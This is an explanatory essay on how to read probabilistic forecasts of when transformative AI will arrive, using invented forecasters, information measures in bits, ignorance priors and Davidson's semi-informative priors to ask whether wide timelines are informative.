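# Forecasting When Transformative or Catastrophic AI Will Arrive: Whether Probabilities Spread over Many Dates Are Informative

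## What a probability distribution over arrival dates says

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability or effect, called the milestone. The arrival date is the date on which AI first reaches it. Forecasters choose different milestones, so two of them can name different dates without disagreeing. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts an AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The philosopher Toby Ord forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects change civilisation. His rough test is that it could take over the world if its aims were not the ones its makers intended, and that it doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

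Hardly anyone claims to know when transformative or catastrophic AI will arrive. Many forecasters instead spread their probability over decades, and people dispute whether such a forecast tells a listener anything. Ord defends these forecasts in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay published by Forethought. Ord argues that informed people disagree too much for anyone to defend a narrow range of years, and that some of those best known for early dates hold very spread-out views themselves. The essay imagines a policymaker who hears such a forecast and concludes that the forecaster has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks this is a pretty good summary but undersells the information in the forecast. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the essay, *Broad timelines*, one commenter described telling people that it could well be between 2030 and 2040, and getting the impression that most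 of them found even this ten-year range "pathetically vague and unhelpful".

### Three invented forecasters

A timeline distribution assigns a probability to every possible arrival date, including "never", and the probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose that in January 2027 three forecasters, Narrow, Wide and Even, each write one down for the same milestone. Even gives 1% to each year for a century. The figures in brackets are running totals.

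| Arrival in | Narrow | Wide | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | 10% (10%) | 15% (15%) | 2% (2%) |
| 2029–31 | 60% (70%) | 20% (35%) | 3% (5%) |
| 2032–36 | 20% (90%) | 20% (55%) | 5% (10%) |
| 2037–46 | 5% (95%) | 20% (75%) | 10% (20%) |
| 2047–66 | 3% (98%) | 10% (85%) | 20% (40%) |
| Later or never | 2% | 15% | 60% |

All three could honestly say "it could be next year or in fifty years", because each leaves some probability at both ends. People who find that sentence empty are right, since it gives only the range of dates the speaker has not ruled out, and nearly everyone has the same range. The distribution adds the weights, which differ greatly among the three. Wide's probability of arrival by the end of 2028 is more than seven times Even's. How much information the weights provide depends on what the listener believed beforehand, so it needs a separate measure.

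The cumulative probability is the running total, the probability that AI has met the milestone by a given date. Forecasters often publish it for only a few dates. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave a 60% chance that AI would reach the "Automated Coder" milestone by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. AI reaches this milestone when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives a 20% chance that this happens between the two dates.

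### Median, mode and interval

The median is the date by which arrival is 50% likely. We can find it from the table by assuming that each forecaster spreads the probability evenly within each period. Narrow gives a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2028 and a 60% chance of arrival in 2029–31. Getting from 10% to 50% takes 40 of those 60 points, or two thirds, so Narrow's median is two thirds of the way through the three years, at the end of 2030. The same arithmetic puts Wide's median in late 2035 and Even's at the end of 2076.

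The mode is the single most likely year, and it can be far from the median. Wide's most likely years are 2027 and 2028, at 7.5% each, because the 20% in each of the next rows covers more years. Yet Wide gives only a 15% chance of arrival in those two years combined. Ord describes a real forecast with this shape, which *AI 2027* co-author Daniel Kokotajlo held in early 2026 for AI that matches top experts. Its mode was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and its median was 2030.

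According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers compared the group's old most likely year, 2027, with a newer figure based on medians and reported the gap as a delay. Kokotajlo's median did move later, from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026, but this is a smaller shift than measuring from 2027 suggests.

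The mean, or ordinary average, does not work as a summary of these distributions, although a newcomer might expect "a ten-year timeline" to refer to it. The forum note *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* points out that any probability on "never" makes the mean infinite or undefined. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks.) Even without "never", a few remote dates make the mean much later. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an old survey, with an answer scale that began in 2012, which asked experts for the year by which human-level AI would be 50% likely. Half named a year before 2040, but the mean answer was 2081. That mean is taken across people rather than within one person's distribution, but remote dates affect both in the same way.

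An 80% interval runs from the date with 10% cumulative probability to the date with 90%. The interval for Narrow runs eight years, from the end of 2028 to the end of 2036, and the interval for Even runs from the end of 2036 to the end of 2116. The interval for Wide starts around the end of April 2028 and ends some time after 2066, if its cumulative probability ever reaches 90%. A distribution is wide when its 80% interval covers decades, as Kokotajlo's did, running from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own distribution for transformative AI had a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead.

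These forecasts can move quickly. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, put the chance of AI that matches top experts before 2028 between 35% and 65%, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. In July, Ord had told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. The two statements are compatible, since a 50% chance of arrival before 2028 leaves 50% for everything after that.

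### "Never", and the chance given that it has not happened yet

Wide's interval may have no upper end because of the last row. Suppose Wide puts 11 of those 15 points on "never". The cumulative probability then levels off at 89%, so there is no date by which arrival is 90% likely. "Never" can mean that the milestone is impossible, that some other disaster comes first, or that governments ban the technology and the ban holds. Making the forecast conditional can exclude some of these possibilities. Since August, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so its figures exclude a lasting ban, however likely one might be.

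Even's forecast of 1% a year gives no probability to "never" or to any date after 2126. It also gives a 90% probability that the milestone will not arrive in the next ten years. A flat distribution is as much an opinion as any other, and at the end of 2026 this one is rather bold, although 1% a year looks modest.

The hazard rate is the probability of arrival in a period, given that arrival has not happened earlier. It equals the probability assigned to the period divided by the probability remaining at its start. Narrow gives 5% to 2037–46 and has 10% remaining at the start of 2037, so its hazard rate for that decade is 50%. Wide gives the decade 20% and has 45% remaining, so its hazard rate is 44%. If the milestone has not arrived by 2037, arrival in that decade is therefore slightly more likely under Narrow than under Wide, even though Narrow originally gave it a quarter as much probability.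 As a real example, Ord read Kokotajlo's distribution as giving 28% to the current US presidential term and 35% to the next. If the current term ends without arrival, 72% remains, and the chance for the next term becomes 35 out of 72, or about 49%.

When every year has equal probability, the hazard rate rises over time. Under Even, it is 1% in 2027 and 2% in 2077, because half the probability was on earlier years. In 2126 it is 100%, meaning that if 99 years pass with no arrival, arrival in the hundredth is certain. Nobody believes this, although it follows directly from the table.

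Other assumptions make the rate fall. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to a report by the researcher Tom Davidson, starts from Laplace's rule of succession. After N years of failure, the rule puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(N + 2). Research on AI had gone 65 years without AGI by 2021, counting from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, so the chance for 2022 was 1/67, or about 1.5%, and every further failure lowers it a little. To turn yearly hazard rates h₁, h₂ and so on into a cumulative probability, multiply the chances of non-arrival and subtract the product from 1:

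P(arrival by year n) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

For 2022 to 2036 this gives 1 − 66/81, or about 19%. Davidson thought the plain rule was far too aggressive, because it would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year. The modified version gave a central estimate of 8% by 2036.

### Arrival is not catastrophe

None of this has been about harm yet. Capable AI could arrive and cause no catastrophe, or cause one years later, so the probability of catastrophe by some date needs two ingredients. One is the timeline distribution. The other is the chance, for each possible arrival date, that arrival then leads to catastrophe before the date in question. Multiply them for each period and add up the results:

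P(catastrophe by T) = sum, over all periods t up to T, of P(arrival in t) × P(catastrophe by T, given arrival in t)

The words "by T" in the last term matter because a late arrival leaves less time for things to go wrong. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, treats the danger as a monthly hazard that adds up. A hazard of 0.01 a month comes to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe in that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. Over five years at the same hazard, it is 45%. So if T is the end of 2036, an arrival in January 2032 is about four times as likely to lead to catastrophe by then as one in January 2036. The paper also allows for a danger that comes with each advance in capability rather than with each month, and that part need not be smaller for a later arrival.

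This example uses Narrow and Wide, with the end of 2036 as the deadline. In each product, the first number comes from the earlier table, and the second is an invented chance that arrival in that period leads to catastrophe by the deadline.

| Arrival in | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | 10% × 20% = 2% | 15% × 30% = 4.5% |
| 2029–31 | 60% × 10% = 6% | 20% × 15% = 3% |
| 2032–36 | 20% × 5% = 1% | 20% × 7.5% = 1.5% |
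| Catastrophe by the end of 2036 | 9% | 9% |

Narrow and Wide reach exactly the same total, but they disagree about how likely arrival is by the deadline and how dangerous it would be. Narrow gives a 90% chance that the milestone arrives by 2036 and rates arrival as fairly safe. Wide rates arrival by then as only slightly more likely than not, but 50% more dangerous than Narrow does in every period. Even could also reach 9% by assigning a 90% chance of catastrophe to an arrival before 2037. If the milestone arrived in 2030, their estimates of the chance of catastrophe would immediately diverge, to 10% for Narrow, 15% for Wide and about 90% for Even.

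Published totals for catastrophe risk are ambiguous in the same way unless they separate the chance that the AI arrives from the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) multiplies six probabilities, 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, to reach about 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070. The first is the chance that building the relevant kind of AI becomes possible and affordable by then, and without it the figure is about 8%. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the arrival date of superintelligent AI separately from the chance that it causes a catastrophe, but one of the estimates it uses for the latter, Ord's 10% for this century, is a total. The paper finds that estimate reasonable on the assumption that arrival this century is very likely. If the chance of arrival were 50%, the same total would imply a 20% chance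 of catastrophe given arrival.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that all such totals are guesses, with no comparable past events or tested theory behind them. Their main evidence is a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster, a forecaster with a strong record on other questions, gave 0.38%. The gap was still this large after the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other. But the two medians alone do not show whether the groups disagreed about when capable AI would arrive or about what it would do. The objection is much stronger for the second question, where there is less evidence.

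Some writers treat the two events as almost the same. *AI Risk timelines*, a forum post of January 2026, takes the date by which AGI is 10% likely as the deadline for preventing catastrophe, and puts that date in 2026. This depends on the further assumption that AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence that nobody could control. For someone who accepts that assumption, the two curves nearly coincide. Under Wide, by contrast, which gives a 30% chance of catastrophe after even the earliest arrivals, the probability of AGI reaches 10% in the spring of 2028, while the probability of catastrophe is still below 10% at the end of 2036.

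## What makes a forecast informative

Someone who calls a wide timeline uninformative could be complaining about any of five properties. Accuracy is how close a single forecast came to the outcome. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many forecasts, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated a distribution is, whatever the outcome. Information is how far a forecast departs from a baseline, which is the distribution that someone with little knowledge of the subject would give. Usefulness is whether anyone who hears the forecast makes better decisions because of it.

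### Sharpness subject to calibration

In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster could say every evening that there is a 30% chance of rain the next day. Over the years the forecasts would be almost perfectly calibrated, but people would learn only how often it rains there, which they could already find in an almanac.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, used a computer simulation to compare an ideal forecaster with a "climatological" one. In each of 10,000 rounds, the program drew a random state of the atmosphere and then an outcome scattered around that state. The ideal forecaster knew the state, while the climatological forecaster ignored it and always gave the long-run spread of outcomes. Both were well calibrated. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals contained the outcome in 90.0% of rounds and the climatological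 forecaster's in 90.7%, but the climatological intervals were 41% wider.

In the same simulation, a master forecaster assigned each round's forecast to one of three students at random. One student aimed too high, one aimed too low, and one spread the probability too widely. Their 90% intervals together contained the outcome 89.5% of the time because their mistakes cancelled out. A calibration check over the whole series therefore hardly revealed that every forecast was faulty.

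Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which means preferring the forecaster with the most concentrated distributions among those whose probabilities match the frequencies of outcomes. They conjectured that this aim is equivalent to aiming for the ideal forecast. They also built examples in which a forecaster passes a weak test of calibration with distributions narrower than the ideal ones, so the principle depends on how demanding the test is. Pal (2009) proved a weak version of the conjecture in *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration*. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) deals with a stricter standard, under which outcomes follow a stated distribution across the occasions when the forecaster states it. Among forecasters who meet that standard, being sharper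 is equivalent to having a better expected score.

The calibration condition guards against forecasts that are confident but unreliable. In a worked example from a course at TU Delft, a Dutch university, three experts each receive a calibration score and an information score, and the product of the two determines how much weight each expert's opinion gets. Expert A has the highest information score, 1.418, but gets less than 0.01% of the weight because of a calibration score of 0.00004. Expert C is nearly as informative, at 1.354, and gets 57% of the weight with a calibration score of 0.327. Almost all the rest goes to Expert B, who is the best calibrated (0.608) but much less informative (0.558).

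Forecasters can also easily achieve calibration by widening their intervals. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) compares statistical methods for predicting how a repeated experiment will turn out. Some methods produced intervals that contained the result at least as often as they should, but only because the intervals were considerably wider. For one project in infant psychology, the intervals were so wide that they were largely uninformative.

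Sharpness alone gives no reason to prefer Narrow, although Wide's much less sharp distribution naturally raises this suspicion. The principle favours Narrow only if both forecasts are calibrated. Calibration is a property of many forecasts, and the milestone will arrive at most once, so this one case can't establish whether either is calibrated.

### Measuring information in bits

A forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow is as sharp as a forecast can be, and is news to nobody. Sharpness leaves out what the listener expected beforehand. Relative entropy puts it in, by comparing the probability p that a forecaster gives to each period with the probability q that the baseline gives to it:

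information = sum, over all periods, of p × log₂(p/q)

The result is in bits. The logarithm is +1 for a period whose probability the forecaster has doubled relative to the baseline, +2 for one whose probability is four times as high, and −1 for one whose probability has halved. The sum weights these numbers by the forecaster's own probabilities. With Even as the baseline, the calculation for the other two forecasters is:

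| Arrival in | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | 0.10 × log₂(0.10/0.02) = 0.23 | 0.15 × log₂(0.15/0.02) = 0.44 |
| 2029–31 | 0.60 × log₂(0.60/0.03) = 2.59 | 0.20 × log₂(0.20/0.03) = 0.55 |
| 2032–36 | 0.20 × log₂(0.20/0.05) = 0.40 | 0.20 × log₂(0.20/0.05) = 0.40 |
| 2037–46 | 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.10) = −0.05 | 0.20 × log₂(0.20/0.10) = 0.20 |
| 2047–66 | 0.03 × log₂(0.03/0.20) = −0.08 | 0.10 × log₂(0.10/0.20) = −0.10 |
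| Later or never | 0.02 × log₂(0.02/0.60) = −0.10 | 0.15 × log₂(0.15/0.60) = −0.30 |
| Total | about 3.0 bits | about 1.2 bits |

A forecaster who agreed with Even, except for being certain that the milestone will arrive before 2077, would rule out half of Even's century and score exactly 1 bit. Wide scores slightly more without ruling out any period, because it weights the periods differently from Even. A forecaster who copied the baseline would score zero, because every ratio would be 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

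Bits measure how much a forecaster asserts, and false assertions count as much as true ones. A forecaster who is 99% sure of 2029, and spreads the remaining 1% as Even would, asserts 6.5 bits, more than twice as much as Narrow. If Wide's probabilities are right, weighting Narrow's logarithms by them gives Narrow's real average gain over Even. That gain is 0.4 bits, far less than the 3.0 Narrow asserted and also less than Wide's 1.2. If Even's probabilities are right, Narrow's gain is −3.3 bits, and a listener would have done better to ignore Narrow. In the weather simulation, by contrast, the ideal forecaster asserted an average of half a bit per round relative to the climatological forecast, and all of it was real gain.

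### Other baselines, other answers

A listener could also start from a baseline other than Even. One might express ignorance by giving each of the six rows the same probability, one sixth. Because later rows cover longer periods, this listener considers arrival in the next two years as likely as arrival in the twenty years from 2047. Another might already hold Wide's view. The information in each forecast, in bits, is then as follows.

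| Forecast | Relative to Even | Relative to equal rows | Relative to Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Wide | 1.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Even | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Relative to equal rows, Wide's forecast contains almost no information. A critic who started from equal rows could fairly complain of learning nothing from Wide, while a listener who started from Even's forecast would have learned a good deal. Even and Narrow score exactly the same against equal rows because their forecasts consist of the same six percentages in a different order. In the last column, a listener who started with Wide's view would have to change it more to agree with Even than to agree with Narrow, although Even looks like the uninformed one. The formula does not determine which baseline represents ignorance, and a figure in bits means little without a stated baseline.

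The grouping of dates also matters. Even gives no probability to "never", and Wide may give it 11%. If "never" had a separate row, the calculation would divide 0.11 by zero, and Wide's information relative to Even would be infinite. The table avoids this only because its last row combines "never" with the dates after 2066. A workable baseline must give some probability to every outcome that a forecaster might consider possible.

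The number of bits in a forecast does not measure how useful it is. A perfect rain forecast contains as many bits for the crew of a submerged submarine as for a farmer with the same expectations, but only the farmer can act on it. A forecast with few bits can still change a decision. If an engineer raises the chance that a wing will fail from 0.1% to 1%, the new forecast contains only 0.02 bits relative to the old one, but the airline grounds the aircraft. Lecture slides from CUSO, a group of Swiss universities, quote the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who said in 1993 that a good forecast should match the forecaster's real judgement, correspond to what happens, and be informative for the user. In the study of language, van Rooij's *Comparing Questions and Answers* uses both entropy and the value of an observation to measure how good an answer is.

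### Preferring a narrow miss to a wide hit

*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three studies in which participants ranked uncertain estimates by preference. ("Graininess" means how coarse or fine an estimate is.) One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Respondents saw two estimates, 140–150 and 50–300, and learned that the correct answer was 159. Only the wide estimate contained it, but 90% of respondents thought the narrow one was better.

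Yaniv and Foster explained such choices as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, with this formula:

L = |t − m|/g + α ln g

Here t is the true answer, m is the midpoint of the estimate, g is its width, and lower values of L are better. The first term is the error divided by the width, so the same error counts for more when the estimate is narrower. The second term penalises width, and α determines how heavily. *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison* (Isengildina and Mattos, 2015) reports the original value of α as 0.74. For the estimate of 140–150, L is 14/10 + 0.74 × ln 10, or 3.1. For 50–300 it is 16/250 + 0.74 × ln 250, or 4.1, so the formula favours the narrower estimate, as the 90% did. The formula adds no extra penalty when the estimate's range excludes the true answer.

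Whether the 90% made a mistake depends on how confident they took the speakers to be. Suppose each range is the middle part of a bell curve. If the ranges are 80% intervals, the wide one gives the true answer about 25 times as much probability as the narrow one does, so the majority chose badly. If they are 50% intervals, the narrow one gives it about four times as much as the wide one, so the majority chose well. *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990) describes an earlier experiment in which participants imagined being a senator and said which of two aides they would prefer to consult in future. A listener making that choice might care about this because a near miss with a narrow range can be good evidence that the aide knows something.

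The 50% reading is closer to how people use ranges. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked 43 people for ranges they were 95% sure of on 42 general-knowledge questions. The ranges contained the truth 43% of the time. To reach 95%, the median respondent would have needed ranges 17 times as wide. For someone who put the US population at 200–260 million, that means a range from below zero to 740 million. The ranges were not significantly wider than those other participants gave without a 95% target. Their widths did correlate with the size of the errors, at 0.76 on average. So a range that someone offers in conversation is a fair guide to how far off they are likely to be, but it doesn't reliably contain the truth.

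The usual explanation for such narrow ranges is overconfidence, but the post *The case for overconfidence is overstated* argues that people narrow their answers because an extremely wide answer helps nobody. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, found evidence for this. Their participants could make an answer as coarse as they liked, but when they knew little, they often gave answers too precise to meet their own standard of confidence, which overconfidence would not explain. When "don't know" was an option, they could choose it instead. AI forecasters probably feel the same pressure to either give a narrower range than they believe or say that nobody knows.

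Later work complicates the 1995 account. Isengildina and Mattos asked 39 students to price forecasts of a share price, given a reference price of $30 for an accurate forecast $4 wide. The students would pay about $4 more for a range that contained the final price, and Isengildina and Mattos concluded that whether a range contained the price mattered more than its width or the size of the error. In the model that fitted best, though, each extra dollar of width lowered the price students would pay by about $2.46, so an increase in width of less than $2 would be enough to cancel the $4 premium. The purchases were hypothetical and the group was small, so the exact amounts should not be taken too seriously.

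In *The boundary effect*, Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018) ran four experiments on forecasts of floods and volcanic eruptions. People judged a forecast accurate if the outcome fell inside the range or on its edge, and largely disregarded how far it was from the value marked as most likely. Listeners who largely disregard the weights in this way would agree that Wide's forecast fits almost any outcome.

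### What listeners mean by "informative"

Ordinary listeners do not seem to mean quite what the formula measures. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, in *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals are more likely*, showed people forecasts of global warming from two teams of scientists, one of 1.1 to 6.4 °C and one of 2.2 to 5.4 °C. Most participants reasonably thought that the wide range conveyed more uncertainty. The wide range contains the narrow one, so it is at least as likely to be right. But when asked which forecast was more certain to be correct, only about 40% chose the wide one. The others chose the narrow one or rated the two as equal. They apparently took the width as a sign of how much the scientists knew.

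Philosophers have found a similar taste for specific answers in guessing. In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) imagine a student, Latif, who has a 38% chance of going to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU. "Yale" is a good guess about where he will go, and "not Yale" is a strange one, although it is more likely to be true. Dorst and Mandelkern propose that guessers trade off the chance of being right against being specific. *Guessing as Compression* instead treats a guess as a compressed form of what the speaker believes, and uses this to explain why people avoid empty answers. Its explanation doesn't need a separate taste for specificity.

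If being specific means ruling out possible answers, a list that gives a percentage for each of the four schools is not specific at all, and neither is a timeline distribution with some probability on every date. Such a list can still contain information as measured by relative entropy, but Latif's percentages contain very little, only 0.12 bits relative to 25% for each school. The people who found a range of 2030 to 2040 "pathetically vague" were probably judging it by how few dates it ruled out. It is reasonable to want a forecast to rule out dates, and Wide cannot do that.

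Dorst and Mandelkern point out that what counts as a good answer also depends on the question. If someone asks whether Latif will go to Yale, "no" becomes the natural guess, although the probabilities have not changed. Similarly, Wide's distribution is a disappointing answer to "In which year will it arrive?", since even the most likely years get only 7.5% each. It is a much better answer to "Will it be here by the end of 2031?", to which Wide gives 35% and Even gives 5%. That difference accounts for about 0.6 of Wide's 1.2 bits.

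## How much doubt should widen the distribution, and in which direction

A critic could ask why Wide's distribution has the width it does. No distribution expresses complete ignorance of the date, because every way of spreading probability over dates amounts to a strong opinion about some of them. Wide therefore can't justify the width by starting from complete ignorance and letting the evidence narrow the distribution.

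### Four versions of knowing nothing

Even gives the same probability to every year of the next century, but its cutoff is not neutral. Someone who knew nothing would have no reason to stop at any particular year. Yet equal probabilities over unlimited time cannot add up to 100%. If each year gets one chance in a million, the total reaches 100% after a million years, with infinitely many years still to come. If each year gets zero, the total is zero. So the forecaster has to choose a last year, and that choice determines the probability for the next decade, which is 10% with a limit of 100 years and 1% with a limit of 1,000.

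The forum post *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of artificial superintelligence within five years. A critic replied that any single decade, out of all the possible ones, starts with a probability far below 1%. If every decade gets the same weight, the next ten together get less than 10%, so the critic was more than 90% sure, before considering any evidence, that the next century would pass without superintelligence.

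A forecaster might instead be unsure whether the wait will be years, decades or centuries, and give equal probability to each doubling of it. A wait of one to two years is then as likely as a wait of two to four years, or of 512 to 1,024. With limits of 1 and 1,024 years, there are ten doublings, each has a 10% probability, and the median is 32 years. This distribution needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, because a wait can be halved indefinitely. Moving the lower limit from one year to one day reduces the median to 20 months.

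Laplace's rule of succession needs no such limits, because it uses the time that has already passed. By the end of 2026, 70 years had passed since the Dartmouth conference without AGI. After N years of failure, the rule gives a k/(N + 1 + k) chance of success within the next k years. For the next ten years, that is 10/81, or 12%.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott also argued from elapsed time. He reasoned that we are probably not observing a process at a special moment in its life. If now is a random point in the wait, there is a 50% chance that we are in its first half, with at least as much time to come as has passed. After T years, the chance that the wait ends within k more years is k/(T + k), which here is 10/80, or 12.5%. The two answers nearly match because Laplace's rule approaches Gott's as the trials get shorter.

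Both answers depend on the date from which we start counting. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an invented dialogue about AI forecasts, dates the start of the deep-learning revolution to 2006, and a footnote mentions the 50,000 years or more that our species has gone without building AGI. The table applies all four rules from January 2027.

| Rule | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Median wait |
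|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per year, up to 100 years | 10% | 100% | 50 years |
| Equal weight per year, up to 1,000 years | 1% | 10% | 500 years |
| Equal weight per doubling, 1 year to 1,024 years | 33% | 66% | 32 years |
| Equal weight per doubling, 1 day to 1,024 years | 64% | 82% | 20 months |
| Laplace, yearly trials since 1956 | 12% | 58% | 71 years |
| Gott, counting from 1956 | 12.5% | 59% | 70 years |
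| Gott, counting from 2006 | 33% | 83% | 20 years |
| Gott, counting from 50,000 years ago | 0.02% | 0.2% | 50,000 years |

Across the rows, the chance of arrival within ten years ranges from 0.02% to 64%, and every row arguably represents ignorance. Equal chances make sense for a shuffled pack of cards because swapping any two cards doesn't change what we know. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the years 2029 and 2929, because we know far more about the world of 2029, including that people will be trying to build AGI then.

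So the choice between the rows has to come from knowledge of the subject. Tom Davidson makes this point about Laplace's rule in a 2021 summary for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. If a new building has stood for a month, the rule suggests that it will stand for about another month, but we know that buildings usually last much longer.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's report, the subject of that summary, adds a little of this knowledge back to the prior, the distribution that someone holds before taking the evidence into account. Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation when AI research began. Each year this person learns how many researchers and how much computing power the field has, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036. His answer is now out of date as a forecast, but the method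 shows how much each assumption contributes.

It starts by defining a trial, an attempt that either produces AGI or fails. In the simplest version each calendar year after 1956 is one trial. The next input is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the very first year. Laplace's value of 1/2 implies a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years of research. Davidson replaced 1/2 with 1/m and chose m by looking at history. After N failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then:

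P(success in the next trial) = 1/(N + m)

Davidson compared AGI with other ambitious scientific goals, such as the atom bomb, which physicists had built by 1945 even though they did not know of the strong nuclear force in 1930. He therefore wanted to allow at least a 5% chance of AGI within the first 50 years of research, which requires a first-trial probability of about 1/1000 or more. He also compared AGI with technologies that transformed work and society. There have perhaps been only two such changes, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and their rarity suggested a ceiling of 1/100. Davidson settled on about 1/300 and called these choices highly subjective.

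Updating on the 64 failed trials through the end of 2020 lowers the chance for the next year from 1/300 to 1/364. A starting chance of 1/2 would fall to 1/66. Decades of failure therefore lower the estimate much more for someone who expected quick success than for someone who always thought the problem was hard.

The size of the update also depends on how firmly the person holds the starting estimate. Epoch AI explains this with "virtual successes", imaginary past successes that the formula adds to the real record. If the starting estimate is 1/100, a hundred failures lower it to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson mostly used one virtual success.

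Combining the yearly chances for 2021 to 2036 gives 4%. This assumes AI research grows at an ordinary rate, so Davidson also used two other definitions of a trial that account for its faster growth. One counts a trial for every 4% increase in the number of researchers, which is a typical year's growth in science. The number of AI researchers was growing by about 11% a year, which makes 2.75 trials a year and raises the estimate to 8%. The other counts a trial for every 20% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems, and gives 15%. Davidson gave each of the three versions an initial weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. The simple weighted average is 0.3 × (4% + 8% + 15%), or about 8%, which matches Davidson's central estimate. The full calculation also reduced the weight of versions that had given AGI a high probability of arriving by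 2020. Davidson's low and high estimates were 1% and 18%.

According to Open Philanthropy, the failure to develop AGI by 2020 tends to keep the probability of AGI by 2036 below 15%, but cannot by itself justify a probability below 5%. This result was useful when some people dismissed AGI because researchers had been promising it for so long.

The method's weakness is that it leaves out other evidence, including how capable AI is. The calendar-year version counts everything that happened in AI from 2021 to 2026 only as six more years without AGI, which lowers the chance for the next year from 1/364 to 1/370. Davidson knew about the omission, and in 2021 thought it made the near-term probabilities too high. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2028 roughly halved the probability of AGI by 2036. By 2026 the omitted evidence suggested that the near-term probabilities were too low. Astral Codex Ten's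 *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that the dates under discussion then ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that later dates mostly came from people who expected current methods to fail.

### Humbali's argument that doubt means later dates

The forecast in that title is a 2020 report by Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra. She estimated when AI developers would have enough computing power for AGI, using comparisons with biology such as the computing power of a human brain. Her median was about 2050. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky attacks this method and says his own behaviour seems to imply a median well before 2050. A character named Humbali then objects that Yudkowsky might be wrong and should move his median towards 2050. Yudkowsky says that Humbali does not speak for Open Philanthropy, but was partly inspired by a real person who found it odd that Yudkowsky would not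 move.

Humbali's argument depends on entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

entropy = −(sum, over all years, of p × log₂ p)

With equal chances over n years this is log₂ n, so it comes to 3.3 bits for a decade and 6.6 bits for Even's century. The argument runs as follows:

1. Yudkowsky might be wrong.
2. A person who might be wrong should hold a less confident distribution, which means one with more entropy.
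3. Expecting AGI before 2050 packs more probability into each year, so Yudkowsky's distribution has less entropy than Cotra's.
4. Doubt should therefore move Yudkowsky's median later.

Yudkowsky's counterexample is a forecast with a median 50,000 years away. It has enormous entropy, so by Humbali's standard it should count as extremely humble. But it gives AGI only a 1.4% chance of arriving in the next thousand years if the yearly chance, given no arrival so far, is constant, or 1% if arrival is equally likely in each of the next 100,000 years. Either way, the forecaster is about 99% sure that AGI will not arrive for a millennium, and Humbali has to admit that this sounds overconfident.

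Humbali then retreats to the view that a median 30 years away, with the probability spread over the next century, is "about as uncertain as anybody could possibly be". By this reasoning, anyone with a later median would be too sure that AGI will not come within 30 years, and anyone with an earlier one would be too sure that it will. Humbali is now treating one particular forecast as the definition of humility, though the same argument could be made for a median 10 or 200 years away by asking about those dates instead.

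The mistake is measuring confidence by entropy. Entropy counts every year equally, so a distribution with more entropy is closer to giving each year the same probability, which is only one of the rules in the table above. If there is no last year, no distribution is the most humble by this measure, because one can always add entropy by spreading the probability over more years.

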